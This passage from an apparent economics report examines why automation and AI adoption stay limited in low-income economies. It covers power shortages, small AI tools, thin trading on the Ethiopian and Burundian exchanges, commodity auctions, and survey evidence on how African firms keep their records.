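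Both papers are about the internet before chatbots, and neither measures automation. A rise in skilled employment does not show that software took over fewer tasks, since a firm can automate its billing and still hire more people. The places near land cables were also unusual, because the cables tend to follow roads and railways between towns, where electricity, schools and customers are more common. Even if the employment gains are real, they occurred where many of the other complements to fast internet already existed, and a remote village with a new connection might gain much less.

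### What firms do when the power fails

Evidence on electricity comes mostly from manufacturing. *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2016) studies factories in India, which was a low-income country for much of the period. Shortages are often worst where industry is growing fast, so simply comparing places with more and fewer shortages would be misleading. The paper instead uses changes in the water available to hydroelectric dams, which affect the supply of power but have little to do with factories' demand for it. It estimates that the average level of shortages cut a plant's revenue by 5–10%. Productivity fell by much less, because a factory can store most of its materials and use them when the power returns.

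Generators protected some plants, but small generators cost more per unit of power than large ones, so shortages hurt small plants more. Small offices that want to use software face the same problem. In the invoice example, the trader who photographs a ledger pays $300 a year for the program and breaks even at about 4,290 invoices. If the program runs on a desktop computer that needs a $600-a-year battery system to stay on through power cuts, the break-even volume rises to about 12,900. With the same battery system, a trader who pays a clerk $24 an hour would break even at about 460 invoices. A phone already has a battery, so running the program on one avoids most of the extra cost.

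Firms also respond to power shortages by changing how they produce. Karen Fisher-Vanden, Erin Mansur and Qiong Wang followed about 23,000 energy-intensive Chinese firms between 1999 and 2004 in *Electricity Shortages and Firm Productivity* (2015). As power became scarcer, the firms seem to have bought more of their parts and materials ready-made instead of making them. This avoided large productivity losses but raised unit costs by about 8%. The firms did not generate noticeably more of their own power.

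In *Electricity Cost and Firm Performance*, also on India, Ama Baafra Abeberese (2017) found that when electricity prices rose, firms moved towards products that take less electricity to make and used fewer machines relative to their other inputs. Power from diesel generators is also expensive, so unreliable grids probably push firms in the same direction. Her study is the most direct evidence that electricity affects whether a firm uses machines at all, and it fits the Atlas's low ratings for physical automation in poor countries.

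Weak power supplies explain missing machines better than they explain missing billing software. A laptop uses very little electricity compared with a furnace or a loom, so the price of power hardly affects the cost of using one. Interruptions matter more, but a cheap battery can deal with many of them.

### The case for small AI

The World Bank responds to these conditions by promoting "small AI", which needs less infrastructure. *Small AI, Big Impact* (World Bank, 2026) uses the term for practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve a specific local problem. They can reach people by text message, voice call or basic phone. The World Bank argues that this puts scarce expertise within reach of millions of people even where electricity, computing power and internet access are limited. Its examples include medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and help for teachers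 with lessons.

Forecasts are the strongest example of an AI service that requires little equipment of its users. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry used AI models to predict when the monsoon would arrive and sent the results to about 38 million farmers, who needed only a phone that could receive text messages. In follow-up telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers told the ministry that they had changed their planting plans. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers may have given the answer they thought a government caller wanted.

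Controlled trials of text messages suggest more modest benefits. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda that sent farmers advice on inputs such as lime, which makes acidic soil more fertile. The messages raised the odds that a farmer would follow the advice by 22%. If 10% of farmers would have followed it anyway, about 12% would do so with the messages. The effect is small, but text messages are cheap, so the programmes could still be good value. The experiments show that text messages can change what farmers do, but none of them used AI. Any further benefit from AI would have to come from better or more personal advice.

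There is little evidence for other kinds of small AI. The World Bank reports that few AI tools for health have been evaluated well enough to justify using them on a large scale.

Basic phones also reach fewer people than is often assumed. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own one. More than a quarter of the population is under ten, so owners make up only about 40% of everyone, compared with the 32% who use the internet. Sharing phones extends the reach of both text messages and the internet.

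A more basic objection is that advice by phone does not automate a firm's work. A farmer who receives a forecast still plants by hand, and a teacher with a better lesson plan still teaches. This is augmentation, as defined in the first section. Often the tool does not even augment existing work, because it provides a service that nobody in the area provided before, like the crop diagnosis for a cooperative without an agronomist. Small AI could therefore spread to every village in Burundi and leave the country's exposure score almost unchanged, since the score depends on whether technology can take over tasks from workers.

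The objection is correct about most of the World Bank's examples, but a better harvest is worth having whether or not it counts as automation. The number of people using such tools is not a sign that a country's firms are about to automate.

Governments in developing countries told the World Bank that skills and connectivity are the main problems for AI used directly with the public, while data are the main problem for AI used inside the administration. Firms surveyed most often cited a lack of knowledge and high costs as reasons for not adopting AI. Firms without power or a connection may never get as far as considering these obstacles, so the survey does not show that infrastructure is unimportant. It suggests that many connected firms still see no use for AI that they can afford.

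Phones can sometimes do a firm's work too. If a trader records each sale on a phone as it happens, the program can add up the bill and update the stock, and nobody has to copy a ledger later. That removes most of the cost of digitizing records, which made automation unprofitable at any volume for the business with the $1.20 clerk. This works for a trader with one shop and one phone, but a wholesaler with three warehouses and ten staff would also need everyone to enter sales in the same system, which a better signal would not achieve.

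## What must a market have before its trading can be automated?

In securities markets, computers can handle the agreement between buyer and seller as well as record the sale. The Atlas's model rated this work as exposed in Australia but unexposed in Burundi, on the grounds that Burundi lacks electronic trading systems. A trading program also needs enough other people who want to trade.

### From decision to settlement

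The Ethiopian Securities Exchange opened in January 2025 and is fully electronic, so its *Main Market Manual* (2026) is a good guide to the steps in a trade. For example, a program that sells bank shares for an investor in Addis Ababa needs live prices and a record of past trades to set the time and asking price of the sale.

The order then has to reach a broker's computer. In Ethiopia, an order entered on a broker's website or phone app goes to the broker's system, which passes it to the exchange. A program could use the same route if the broker let programs connect and the rules allowed it. The European Union, for example, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and notify the regulator, because a faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices.

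Before accepting the order, the exchange's computer checks that the price is within the day's limits and that the seller owns the shares. For a purchase, it checks that the buyer has enough cash with the broker. The computer can confirm ownership without help because a central securities depository keeps electronic records. If the shares were held as paper certificates, somebody would have to inspect them first.

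An accepted order enters the order book, which lists offers to buy and sell from the best price to the worst, with earlier orders first when prices are equal. From 9:00 to 9:30, the computer collects orders and calculates the opening price at which the most shares could change hands. From 9:30 to 15:00, it makes a trade whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's. After a trade, the depository moves the shares to the buyer and the money goes to the seller, which completes the settlement.

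| What the program has to do | If orders and records are on paper | If the market is electronic but has few trades |
|---|---|---|
| Decide when to sell | Prices arrive late or by phone | The last price may be days old, with few past trades to learn from |
| Send the order | Someone has to phone or fill in a form | Works |
| Pass the checks | Someone has to inspect certificates and balances | Works |
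| Find a buyer | A broker has to look for one | Works only if somebody has made an offer |
| Settle the trade | Clerks have to transfer certificates and payment | Works |

A trading program is more useful in a market with many offers. Suppose an order book contains offers to buy 100 shares at 1,180 birr, 50 at 1,150 and 30 at 1,050. A program that sells 180 shares at once receives 207,000 birr, which is 2.5% less than if it had sold every share at the best price. In a busy market, it could avoid most of that loss by selling in small batches as new buyers arrived, which is much of what trading algorithms do for large investors. If a new buyer arrives only every few days, splitting the order helps very little, and the seller might do better to have a broker phone likely buyers.

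### What Burundi had in 2026

An exchange launched in Burundi on 12 December 2025 with nine financial institutions as shareholders, including the central bank, according to the newspaper Burundi Eco (2026). The largest shareholder is the commercial bank Bancobu, which holds 27% and provides the exchange with offices in its new building in Bujumbura.

In March 2026, the market offered only Treasury bonds and a fund that invests in property, with no company shares. By August, regulators from across East Africa described the exchange as operational and government bonds as listed, according to Capital Markets Authority Uganda's *Taking Stock of the Achievements in Regional Capital Markets* (2026).

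The market also had few people whose work a program could take over. Burundi's regulator counted eight licensed intermediaries, including the exchange itself and an auditor. The list in Burundi Eco has two investment banks but no firm described as a broker. Very few Burundians can therefore have been doing the task that the Atlas's model rated, which was trading securities on behalf of investment dealers.

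Some of the electronic systems are older than the exchange. A 2022 regulation from the central bank, the Bank of the Republic of Burundi, governs an electronic depository connected to the national payment system. Under the regulation, banks can start, match and settle trades from their own computers, and the system rejects a sale if the seller does not have the securities. The regulation does not show how much banks use the system.

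The central bank has also chosen LSEG, the group that owns the London Stock Exchange, to supply systems for trading currencies, lending between banks, holding auctions and monitoring the market. The announcement does not mention share trading. Burundi's regulator still listed further digitization among its plans for the market in 2026.

The model's explanation was too broad, since Burundi had electronic ownership records and settlement rules years before the Atlas appeared. The model's rating is still probably right, because there is no clear sign of an electronic order book for shares, and a program connected to one would have had no shares to trade. Programs can also trade government bonds, but a bond is not traded after the first sale if its owner keeps it until it matures.

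### An electronic exchange with an hour between trades

Ethiopia has the systems that Burundi may lack. Its full depository began operating on 22 November 2025, according to the National Bank of Ethiopia (2025). Addis Fortune's *Capital Market Deepens as ESX Onboards Investment Banks* reports that seven firms had the right to trade on the exchange in May 2026.

Ethiopia's stock exchange has far fewer trades than a program would need. In the week of 18–22 May 2026, investors made 84 trades in the shares of three banks, worth about $100,000 in total, according to Kana Television's *Ethiopia’s 18-month-old Stock Exchange Has Four Listed Companies, 19,000 New Investors* (2026). That averages about one trade an hour in each bank's shares. The Nigerian Exchange's *Market Report for November 21st, 2025* (2025) records 107,998 trades in one week, almost 1,300 times as many.

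With so few trades, it is hard to tell whether a program works. Suppose a program predicts the direction of the next price change correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. It would take about 2,500 independent predictions to be reasonably sure that this was not luck. At 28 trades a week, collecting that many from a single bank's shares would take about 20 months, and the market could easily change in that time.

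Automation would also save little labour. Each trade has a buyer and a seller, so the seven firms together handled 168 completed orders that week, or about five per firm per working day, which a broker's staff can enter by hand. As with the trader's invoices earlier, the fixed cost of automation would be spread over very few transactions.

Trading grew quickly after that, but mostly in value. Capital Ethiopia's *ESX Equity Market surpasses 1Billion Birr* (2026) reports that 350,111 shares changed hands for 1.025 billion birr in the week of 15–19 June. The value was 64 times as high as in the May week, but the number of trades, at 279, was only 3.3 times as high, so the average trade grew from about 190,000 birr to 3.7 million. The average price per share was about 2,930 birr, close to the price of Awash Bank's shares and far above that of the other three companies, so most of the shares traded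 were probably Awash's. A few large investors may account for much of this trading, which would give a program little more to learn from than the May week did.

The same exchange handles much larger sums in loans between banks. Overnight and seven-day loans came to about 116 billion birr in the record week, more than 100 times the value of the shares traded. Banks need short-term cash every day, while most shareholders have no particular reason to sell. For example, Kana Television reported that when Ethio Telecom's shares stood at 380 birr, a whole session passed without a trade because there were buyers at that price but no sellers.

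Abay Bank became the fifth company to list on the Ethiopian Securities Exchange on 25 June, according to Addis Fortune's *Abay Bank Lists on Ethiopian Securities Exchange as Fifth Entrant* (2026). The exchange has since announced the listing of Sidama Bank and Awash Insurance in its *News and Resources*. It had hoped for nine listings by 7 July. According to Capital Ethiopia, the exchange's strategic plan sets targets of 50 listed companies and 3 million retail investors by 2029. There were 19,400 investor accounts in mid-2026.

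Rwanda's experience suggests that Ethiopia will find it difficult to reach 50 listed companies. The Rwanda Stock Exchange turned fifteen in February and lists 10 companies, five of them cross-listed from Kenya and South Africa, along with 85 Treasury bonds (Rwanda Stock Exchange, 2026). Ethiopia's exchange could grow faster, because the country has about nine times Rwanda's population and more than 70 companies with share prospectuses under review.

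### Does an electronic platform bring its own trade?

Some evidence suggests that trade follows once a platform exists. In *Financial Market Design and the Equity Premium*, Pankaj Jain (2005) recorded when the leading exchanges of 120 countries announced and introduced electronic trading. He then examined what happened to share prices, trading and the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe government debt.

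Jain found that the premium fell after exchanges introduced electronic trading, especially in emerging markets. A lower premium makes it cheaper for companies to raise money by selling shares. Share prices rose when exchanges announced the change, as one would expect if investors thought shares would become easier to sell. Turnover also increased.

Exchanges choose when to automate, and governments often open markets to foreigners or improve settlement at around the same time, so electronic trading may not explain all of Jain's results. The exchanges that moved off the trading floor already had companies, brokers and investors. The results are therefore good evidence that a better platform can increase trade on an existing market, but much weaker evidence about a new exchange like Burundi's.

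An electronic exchange may have no automated trading, because people can enter every order themselves. In *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality* (2021), Ekkehart Boehmer, Kingsley Fong and Juan Wu studied the effects of trading programs in 42 stock markets, including emerging ones, from 2001 to 2011. They estimated the amount of algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded, since programs place and cancel far more orders than people do.

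Algorithmic traders may choose markets that are already busy, so simply comparing markets with more and less algorithmic trading could confuse cause and effect. Boehmer and colleagues therefore used the dates when exchanges first let traders install computers next to the exchange's own, which makes fast automated trading more attractive. On average, more algorithmic trading made shares easier to trade and prices more informative, but also more volatile. In the smallest companies, however, it made shares harder to trade.

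The result for small companies matters most for Ethiopia. In principle, a program could supply missing offers by acting as a market maker, which constantly offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one. Someone would still have to supply the money and bear any losses. If there is only one trade an hour, the program may have to hold shares for days before it can sell them. The share price could fall in that time by more than the program earns from the gap between its two prices, so its owner would have to widen the gap or stop trading.

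### Phones, fish and crop auctions

Far more people in poor countries sell fish or grain than shares, and better information can help those markets even without automation. The best-known evidence comes from Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007), a study of sardine fishing in the Indian state of Kerala. Fishermen usually sold their catch at their home beach because they could not find out prices elsewhere while at sea. One morning in January 1997, 11 boats at one beach had no buyers, while 27 buyers at two beaches within 15 kilometres had no fish to buy.

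Mobile phone coverage then reached different parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing boats at 15 beach markets every week and compared areas before and after phones arrived. Fishermen began calling ahead and going where prices were better. The spread in prices between markets, measured by the standard deviation, fell from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less. Waste, previously 5–8% of the catch, almost disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and consumer prices fell by about 4%.

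The phones did this without taking over any part of the sale. The market also suited them unusually well, because buyers could inspect the fish on the beach and a boat could easily change course. *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India* (Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell, 2013) found that price information was less decisive for many fishers. Its usefulness depended on the region, the type of boat and the fisher's ties to the agents who sold the catch.

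The Indian state of Karnataka went further by making the auction itself electronic. From 2014, it connected its regulated wholesale crop markets to one online platform, so that a trader with a single licence could bid in any of them. *The Impact of Unifying Agricultural Wholesale Markets on Prices and Farmers' Profitability* (Retsef Levi, Manoj Rajan and colleagues, 2020) evaluates the platform by comparing price changes in the markets that joined with those in markets outside it.

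The platform raised prices by 5.1% for paddy (unmilled rice), 3.6% for groundnuts and 3.5% for maize. Small price rises can matter a lot to farmers with thin margins. If a crop sells for $100 and costs $90 to grow, a 5.1% price rise increases the profit from $10 to $15.10. Levi and colleagues estimate that profits on the three crops rose by 36% to 159%.

Levi and colleagues found that trading by computer had no significant effect on the prices of cotton, green gram or pigeon peas. They link the differences between crops partly to how efficient the bidding was and how much a few buyers dominated the market. If three local traders buy most of a crop, they can agree on a low price online as easily as in person.

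By November 2019, traders had bought 62.8 million tonnes of crops on Karnataka's platform, worth $21.7 billion. Farmers were already bringing crops to the same markets and buyers were already bidding there, so Karnataka did not have to build this trade from nothing. That makes Karnataka's markets much better candidates for automation than Burundi's exchange, even though they deal in sacks of maize rather than electronic records.

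### Why traders stay away

Other electronic commodity markets have attracted far less trade. *Why Are African Commodity Exchanges Languishing?* (Nicholas Sitko and Thomas Jayne, 2012) is a case study of one that opened in Zambia in 2007. Trading volume was low, so each trade had to bear a large share of the fixed costs, which kept more traders away. Traders also worried that brokers would put their own interests first, and banks showed little commitment to financing trade through the exchange.

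Grain is harder to sell to a distant buyer than shares are, because its quality varies. Every ordinary share in Awash Bank is the same, but one sack of maize may be dry and another mouldy. A distant buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer a price that allows for the risk of mould. A farmer with good maize gets a better price from a local trader who can open the sack, so the best grain stays out of the online market. Independent grading and secure warehouses can fix this, but they are expensive for small lots.

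Ethiopia's commodity exchange, which is separate from its securities exchange, opened in 2008 and graded goods in its own warehouses, but traders brought it very little grain. Its volume grew only after the government required most coffee to go through it later that year. Grading also disadvantaged some sellers because it mixed coffee from different farms, which made it harder for buyers of speciality coffee to trace what they had bought.

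Credit can keep farmers with a trader who pays less. In an invented example, a farmer borrows $50 from a trader for three months before the harvest, without interest, and promises to sell the trader the crop. The crop would fetch $300 online, but the trader pays 4% less, which costs the farmer $12. If the only other lender charges 10% a month, the same loan would cost $15 in interest. The farmer is better off selling to the trader, even if a phone shows the higher price. An online auction would have to offer credit too, or raise prices by more than 4%.

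The trader can lend on these terms because the two know each other. *Returns to Social Network Capital among Traders* (Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten, 2002) reports that agricultural traders in Madagascar who knew more people in the business had larger sales, even after controlling for differences in equipment, money and skills. The contacts may not have caused all of the extra sales, since successful traders may make more friends. But contacts are useful where courts are slow, because a trader who knows the buyer can deliver grain today and expect payment next week.

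A securities exchange needs much less trust of this kind. Ethiopia's system checks that the seller has the shares and the buyer has the cash before it accepts an order, so neither side has to know the other. A grain market could do something similar by holding the buyer's payment until a warehouse confirms the delivery. But many small traders could not use such a system, because they pay for a load with the money they get from reselling it.

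### What investment can supply

A government or donor can buy an order book, a depository and a connection to brokers. Ethiopia had all three within a year of its first listing. Trading volume cannot be bought in the same way, because it depends on whether companies want outside shareholders, households have savings to invest and owners want to sell. If Burundi introduced an electronic order book, the Atlas's stated reason for Burundi's low rating would no longer apply, but trading there would still be barely worth automating.

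Small countries can try to pool their trading volume. The regional exchange in Abidjan serves eight West African countries, including Mali and Guinea-Bissau, and lists more than 40 companies. It was also one of the first seven members of the African Exchanges Linkage Project, along with the exchanges in Johannesburg, Nairobi and Lagos. Since late 2022, the project has let a broker in one member market send orders to a broker in another. A program could use such a link to trade shares in a busy market even if its home exchange remained small.

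The African Development Bank has provided a $9 million grant to connect East Africa's capital markets and payment systems, and Capital Markets Authority Uganda reports that part of it will support a platform for trading listed securities across borders. There is also a plan to trade government bonds across borders, which would require better trading systems and more uniform rules, according to Burundi Times' *What Cross-Border bond trading means for investors in Burundi*. A Burundian who wants Kenyan shares will still need Kenyan shillings to pay for them, and the head of Burundi's regulator told Burundi Eco that a shortage of foreign currency was one of the market's main difficulties.

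## How much of the work in poorer economies already runs through business software?

An electronic exchange accepts orders only in a fixed format, so every trade leaves a record that a program can read. Few other businesses require this. A wholesaler may record a cement sale in a ledger or a spreadsheet, or leave it to the memory of the person who loaded the truck. The Atlas's model had no figures on how common each practice is, but a World Bank survey provides them.

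### One invoice in three firms

An AI system that handles bills, stock or payroll needs the facts in digital form. It must also be able to recognise when two entries refer to the same customer, product or employee, and have permission to make changes in the firm's systems. Suppose a builder called Jean buys 40 bags of cement and has 30 days to pay.

In a firm that works on paper, the storekeeper writes "Jean, 40 cem." on a delivery slip. A clerk finds the price on a list, writes out the invoice and copies the amount into a ledger of debts. An AI system cannot do this work until somebody types in or photographs the slip. Even then, it cannot tell which of three customers called Jean bought the cement, which brand it was, or whether that customer gets a discount. The clerk knows all of this but has never needed to write it down.

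In a firm that uses spreadsheets, the clerk types the sale into a file, and an AI system can read the file and draft the invoice. But the same product may be listed as "cement 50 kg" in the sales file and "cmt 50" in the stock file on another computer. The system can guess that the two match, but if it is wrong, the stock count will be wrong too, and perhaps nobody will notice until the cement runs out.

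In a firm with an ERP system, Jean has a customer number and the cement has an item code. When the clerk enters the order, the software checks Jean's credit limit and the stock. When the storekeeper confirms the delivery, the software deducts the cement from the stock record, issues the invoice and records the debt. The firm can let an AI agent issue invoices below $1,000 but not change prices, and the software logs what the agent does.

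AI is easiest to use in the third firm, but that firm has the least routine billing left to automate, because ordinary rules already produce the invoice. An agent would mostly handle exceptions, such as Jean's complaint that only 38 bags arrived. In the paper-based firm, most of the possible labour savings would come from the ERP system, not from AI.

### What firms have and what they use

The World Bank's Firm-level Adoption of Technology survey, which Garg and colleagues used to test the Atlas, is the best source on which of these firms is typical. *Technology Sophistication Across Establishments* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2025) describes the survey's interviews with 21,055 establishments, each with at least five workers, in 15 countries between 2019 and 2023.

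Older surveys usually asked whether a firm had a computer or some other advanced technology. The answers show little about how firms without the technology work, or what the others use it for. The World Bank's team instead divided a firm's work into business functions. Seven are general, such as administration, sales and payments, and another 56 are specific to a sector, such as harvesting in agriculture or pricing in retail. More than 50 experts helped list 305 technologies for these functions and rank them from simplest to most advanced.

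Interviewers ask about each method separately, then ask which one the firm uses most. They avoid the word "technology", so that managers feel less pressure to sound modern. Each function gets two scores from 1 to 5, one for the most advanced method the firm has and one for the method it uses most:

score = 1 + 4 × (rank of the method − 1) / (highest rank − 1)

Administration, which covers accounts, finance and staff records, is scored from 1 to 5 according to the method used. A firm that owns an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system but keeps most of its accounts by hand would score 5 for its best method and 1 for its most-used one.

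The table shows how firms that have computers handle administration. The shares come from *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz 2022) and cover eight countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Kenya and Senegal but also South Korea. The prices are for leading international brands.

| Method | Price per user per month | Firms that use it | Firms that use it most |
|---|---|---|---|
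| Handwriting | – | 66.2% | 19.5% |
| Standard software, such as spreadsheets | $12–18 | 87.6% | 47.5% |
| Mobile apps or digital platforms | $30–200 | 22.3% | 0.9% |
| Specialised software | $120–600 | 49.4% | 21.1% |
| ERP system | over $1,700 | 21.1% | 10.6% |

About a fifth of firms with computers still do most of their administration by hand. The prices help to explain why so few firms are in the last two rows. At the wage of $1.20 an hour from the earlier invoice example, an ERP licence for one user costs as much as eight full-time clerks. Free open-source ERP programs exist, but a firm still has to pay somebody to set them up and train the staff.

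The gap between the best method a firm has and the one it uses most also appears outside administration. Where firms used several methods for a function, the most-used method was not the most advanced one in 62% of cases, ranging from 51% in South Korea to 83% in Burkina Faso. Firms that had adopted an advanced technology early did not use it noticeably more than recent adopters, which suggests that the gap does not close as staff get used to a new system. National income also correlates more closely with the methods firms use most (0.94) than with the best methods they have (0.78).

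If a firm uses its ERP system only some of the time, the system records only some of its sales. An AI agent that checks stock there may offer customers cement that left the warehouse last week. A survey that counted ERP licences would still classify the firm as ready for automation.

The answers contain a fair amount of error. When the team interviewed about 100 Kenyan firms again, their two sets of yes-or-no answers had a correlation of 0.73, and only 0.65 for administration. The survey is reliable enough to show that handwriting is common, but differences of a few percentage points between countries mean little.

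### How far software reaches in poorer countries

The World Bank's book *Digital Opportunities in African Businesses* reports that more than half of formal firms with at least five workers in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Senegal do their administration mainly by hand. About 35% use specialised apps or software or an ERP system for this work, but only 14% use one of these as their main method.

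In Malawi, about 78% of firms do their administration mainly by hand or with standard software such as spreadsheets, according to Cirera, Comin and colleagues (2021) in *Firm-level Technology Adoption in Malawi’s Formal Sector*. Another 18% mainly use specialised software, and 2.8% mainly use an ERP system. Software use is probably lower across Malawian business as a whole, because the sample includes only formal firms outside farming, and 22% of them are at least 10% foreign-owned.

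| Malawi's formal firms | 5–19 workers | 20–99 workers | 100 or more workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a computer | 70.0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Have internet access | 60.6% | 77.2% | 97.8% |
| Average number of computers | 2.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |

As firms get larger, their equipment increases much faster than the sophistication of their work. The average score for the most-used method in general functions is 1.4 in small Malawian firms and 2.1 in large ones. A spreadsheet scores 2 in administration, so even a company with 30 computers does its office work at roughly that level. In retail, where the sample is nearly all small shops, 65% of firms keep their stock records mainly by hand, so an AI system that reorders goods would have no digital stock records to use in most of them.

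The share of firms that use such software is also a poor guide to the share of workers they employ. The World Bank estimates that firms with 100 or more workers employ only 6% of Africa's workers, and firms with between 5 and 100 workers another 9%. The rest work in businesses with fewer than five people, and most are self-employed. If every large firm and 14% of small and medium-sized firms ran their administration mainly on specialised software, those firms would employ about 7% of African workers. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from six countries to the whole continent. It probably overstates how much work runs through such software, because it assumes that all large firms use it and counts many workers who never use it themselves.

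### Firms with no books

Most of the remaining workers are in the informal economy, in businesses that have not registered with the authorities or do not keep formal accounts. The technology survey mostly leaves out these businesses, but in Senegal it includes informal firms with at least five workers. On a scale of 1 to 5, these firms average 1.18 for general functions, compared with 1.69 for formal firms. A firm could score 1.18 by being at the lowest level in more than four out of five functions and one level higher in the rest.

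Part of this difference comes from how formal firms are defined. Senegal's statistical agency counts a firm as formal only if it has registered and adopted a standard accounting system. An informal firm there may therefore be informal because it lacks the books that billing software would need.

Business software is even rarer in smaller businesses. *Digital Technology uses among Microenterprises* examines more than 3,300 of them in seven African countries. Over 70% were informal, and more than half had no full-time workers besides the owner. Fewer than 6% used a computer, and only half of those, or at most about 3% of all the microenterprises, used software for accounts, stock or sales. Girollet (2023), in *Digital divides among micro-sized firms*, also finds that African businesses are less likely to use digital technology if they are highly informal, earn little or have no access to financial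 services. These conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much informality itself contributes.

IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, reports in *Digital Technologies Are a Useful Yet Underutilized Tool for African Microenterprises* (2023) that 71% of owners without a smartphone or computer in the business saw no need for one. IFC notes that businesses with these devices have higher sales and profits. But successful owners can also afford more devices, and owners without them may be right about their own business. A woman who sells tomatoes alone, for example, can see her stock and remember who owes her money.

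Business owners who have never declared their sales may also prefer not to have a record of them that a tax inspector could read. But records can help a business borrow. According to a May 2026 allAfrica report, a World Bank study found that receiving digital payments reduced a firm's chance of being completely excluded from credit by 3.3 percentage points, or 22% of the average rate. Banks could see the money coming in, which partly made up for missing accounts. The effect was strongest among the smallest firms.

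### Does one digital record lead to another?

Many governments now make firms issue invoices electronically or ring up sales on a device that reports to the tax office. These rules create the kind of record that automation needs, with the date, tax number and amount always in the same place. Firms could then be more willing to buy accounting software, since they would no longer have to pay someone to type in old invoices. But the rules could also just add work, if clerks still write each sale in the ledger and then enter it again on the government's website.

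Research on these reforms has concentrated on tax. *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance* (Matthieu Bellon, Era Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) used Peru's gradual introduction of electronic invoices to measure their effect. Firms reported over 5% more sales, purchases and value added in the first year, with the largest effects among small firms and in sectors where evasion was common. *Can ICTs Increase Tax Compliance?* (Giulia Mascagni, Andualem Mengistu and Firew Woldeyes, 2021) found that Ethiopian firms with electronic sales registers declared more sales but also higher costs. Both studies rely on tax records, which do not show whether a firm went on to automate its stock or payroll. The results suggest, though, that small firms had been hiding sales and so had a reason to avoid digital records.

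Digital payments are the closest available comparison to business software, and the figures are not encouraging. In the six African countries in the World Bank's data, 61% of formal firms accept or make digital payments, but only 7% use them as their main method. Two out of three firms with digital payments had not adopted digital technology for any other function. Mobile money records each payment but not what the customer bought.

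### Why firms leave better methods unused

A firm can fail to adopt a profitable technique because the people who would have to use it would be worse off. David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a study of football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. They invented a cutting tool that wasted less artificial leather and gave it to randomly chosen firms. Almost every firm stood to gain, but after 15 months few were using it.

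The firms paid their cutters by the piece, so a cutter who switched to the new tool earned less at first because the work went more slowly, while the owner kept the savings on material. Some workers told owners that the tool was no good. Atkin and colleagues then offered one cutter and one printer in some of the firms about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they had mastered the tool. Adoption rose significantly, though the payment was small for a firm. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the payment from that of the demonstration, since owners also saw that the tool worked.

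Stock software could easily meet the same resistance. A storekeeper who has to fill in both the ledger and the computer does more work for the same wage. Storekeepers may also object because an accurate stock count shows when bags go missing. If AI reduces the work of entering data, it deals with the first objection but strengthens the second.

Cirera and colleagues cannot observe such conflicts in their survey, but they find that firms underuse their best methods more often if they have had a loan application rejected, employ fewer graduates or are family-owned. Underuse is also greater where managers overestimate how advanced their firm is. In Malawi, about three-quarters of small and medium-sized firms named weak or uncertain demand among their three main obstacles to new technology. This agrees with the earlier break-even calculation, in which a trader with few invoices had no reason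 to buy software.

Management also seems to matter. The survey asks about four practices, including whether managers set targets and how often they review performance. Firms that do better on these practices use more advanced methods in every comparison of the two scores, though management is only weakly linked to the gap between the scores. In Malawi, tracking at least ten performance indicators is associated with a 0.44 higher score for general functions, a large difference given the average of 1.64. Comin, Cirera and colleagues also stress good management in *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Vietnam* (2021). But causation could run either way, because a manager who wants ten indicators every month needs software to produce them, and having the software makes them easy to get.

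An experiment in India gives some support to the view that better management comes before greater use of computers. Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants. In the 2011 working-paper version of *Does Management Matter?*, they reported that these plants began to use computers more, because the new practices required them to collect and analyse data. The plants were large, so the result may not apply to a shop with five workers.

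Cirera and colleagues find that more advanced methods go with higher productivity at least as strongly in their poorer group of countries as in the richer one. They argue that this counts against the explanation suggested by the theories of appropriate technology discussed earlier, that firms in poor countries use simple methods because advanced ones would not be profitable there. The finding is reasonable evidence that ERP systems can be useful outside rich countries. It is weaker evidence that firms without them would benefit from adopting them, since the adopters presumably include those with the most to gain. The "poorer" group is also very broad, including both Chile and Burkina Faso.

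### Can small firms skip the ERP system?

Chat-based AI might make much of this history irrelevant. A shopkeeper could photograph receipts, or say into a phone that Jean took 40 bags, and ask at the end of the month who still owes money. The program would organize the records, which firms now buy software and train clerks to do. The World Bank sees promise in such tools, including simple accounting apps and speech recognition for owners who cannot read or who speak a local dialect.

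Sub-Saharan Africa has skipped a stage of technology before, adopting mobile phones without first adopting landlines widely. In 2000, it had 1.4 landlines per 100 people, compared with 68 in North America. It never had more than 2 landlines per 100 people, but by 2022 it had 84 mobile subscriptions per 100.

Firms have seldom changed their business methods in this way. Brookings' *Leapfrogging is rare*, a commentary by the survey team, argues that firms mostly upgrade step by step. The survey data support this, since firms that used several methods for a function had kept the simplest one in 70% of cases. But most of the interviews took place before chatbots were widely available. Firms may also have moved gradually because each step required skills learned on the previous one, and a program that understands ordinary speech could remove that requirement.

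Mobile apps are a more worrying precedent. Bookkeeping apps cost much less than an ERP system and need less training. Yet while 22% of firms with computers use an app or digital platform for administration, fewer than 1% use one as their main method. A chatbot is easier to use than most apps, but the same owners would decide whether to adopt it, and many of them see no need for it.

In the story of Jean's invoice, AI does make paper records cheaper to digitize, and it can work out that "cmt 50" probably means a 50-kilogram bag of cement. But to identify who owes money, it must also keep a lasting list of customers, products and payments and update it consistently. The shopkeeper then has accounting software with easier data entry, which avoids the licence and the training course but still requires complete records.

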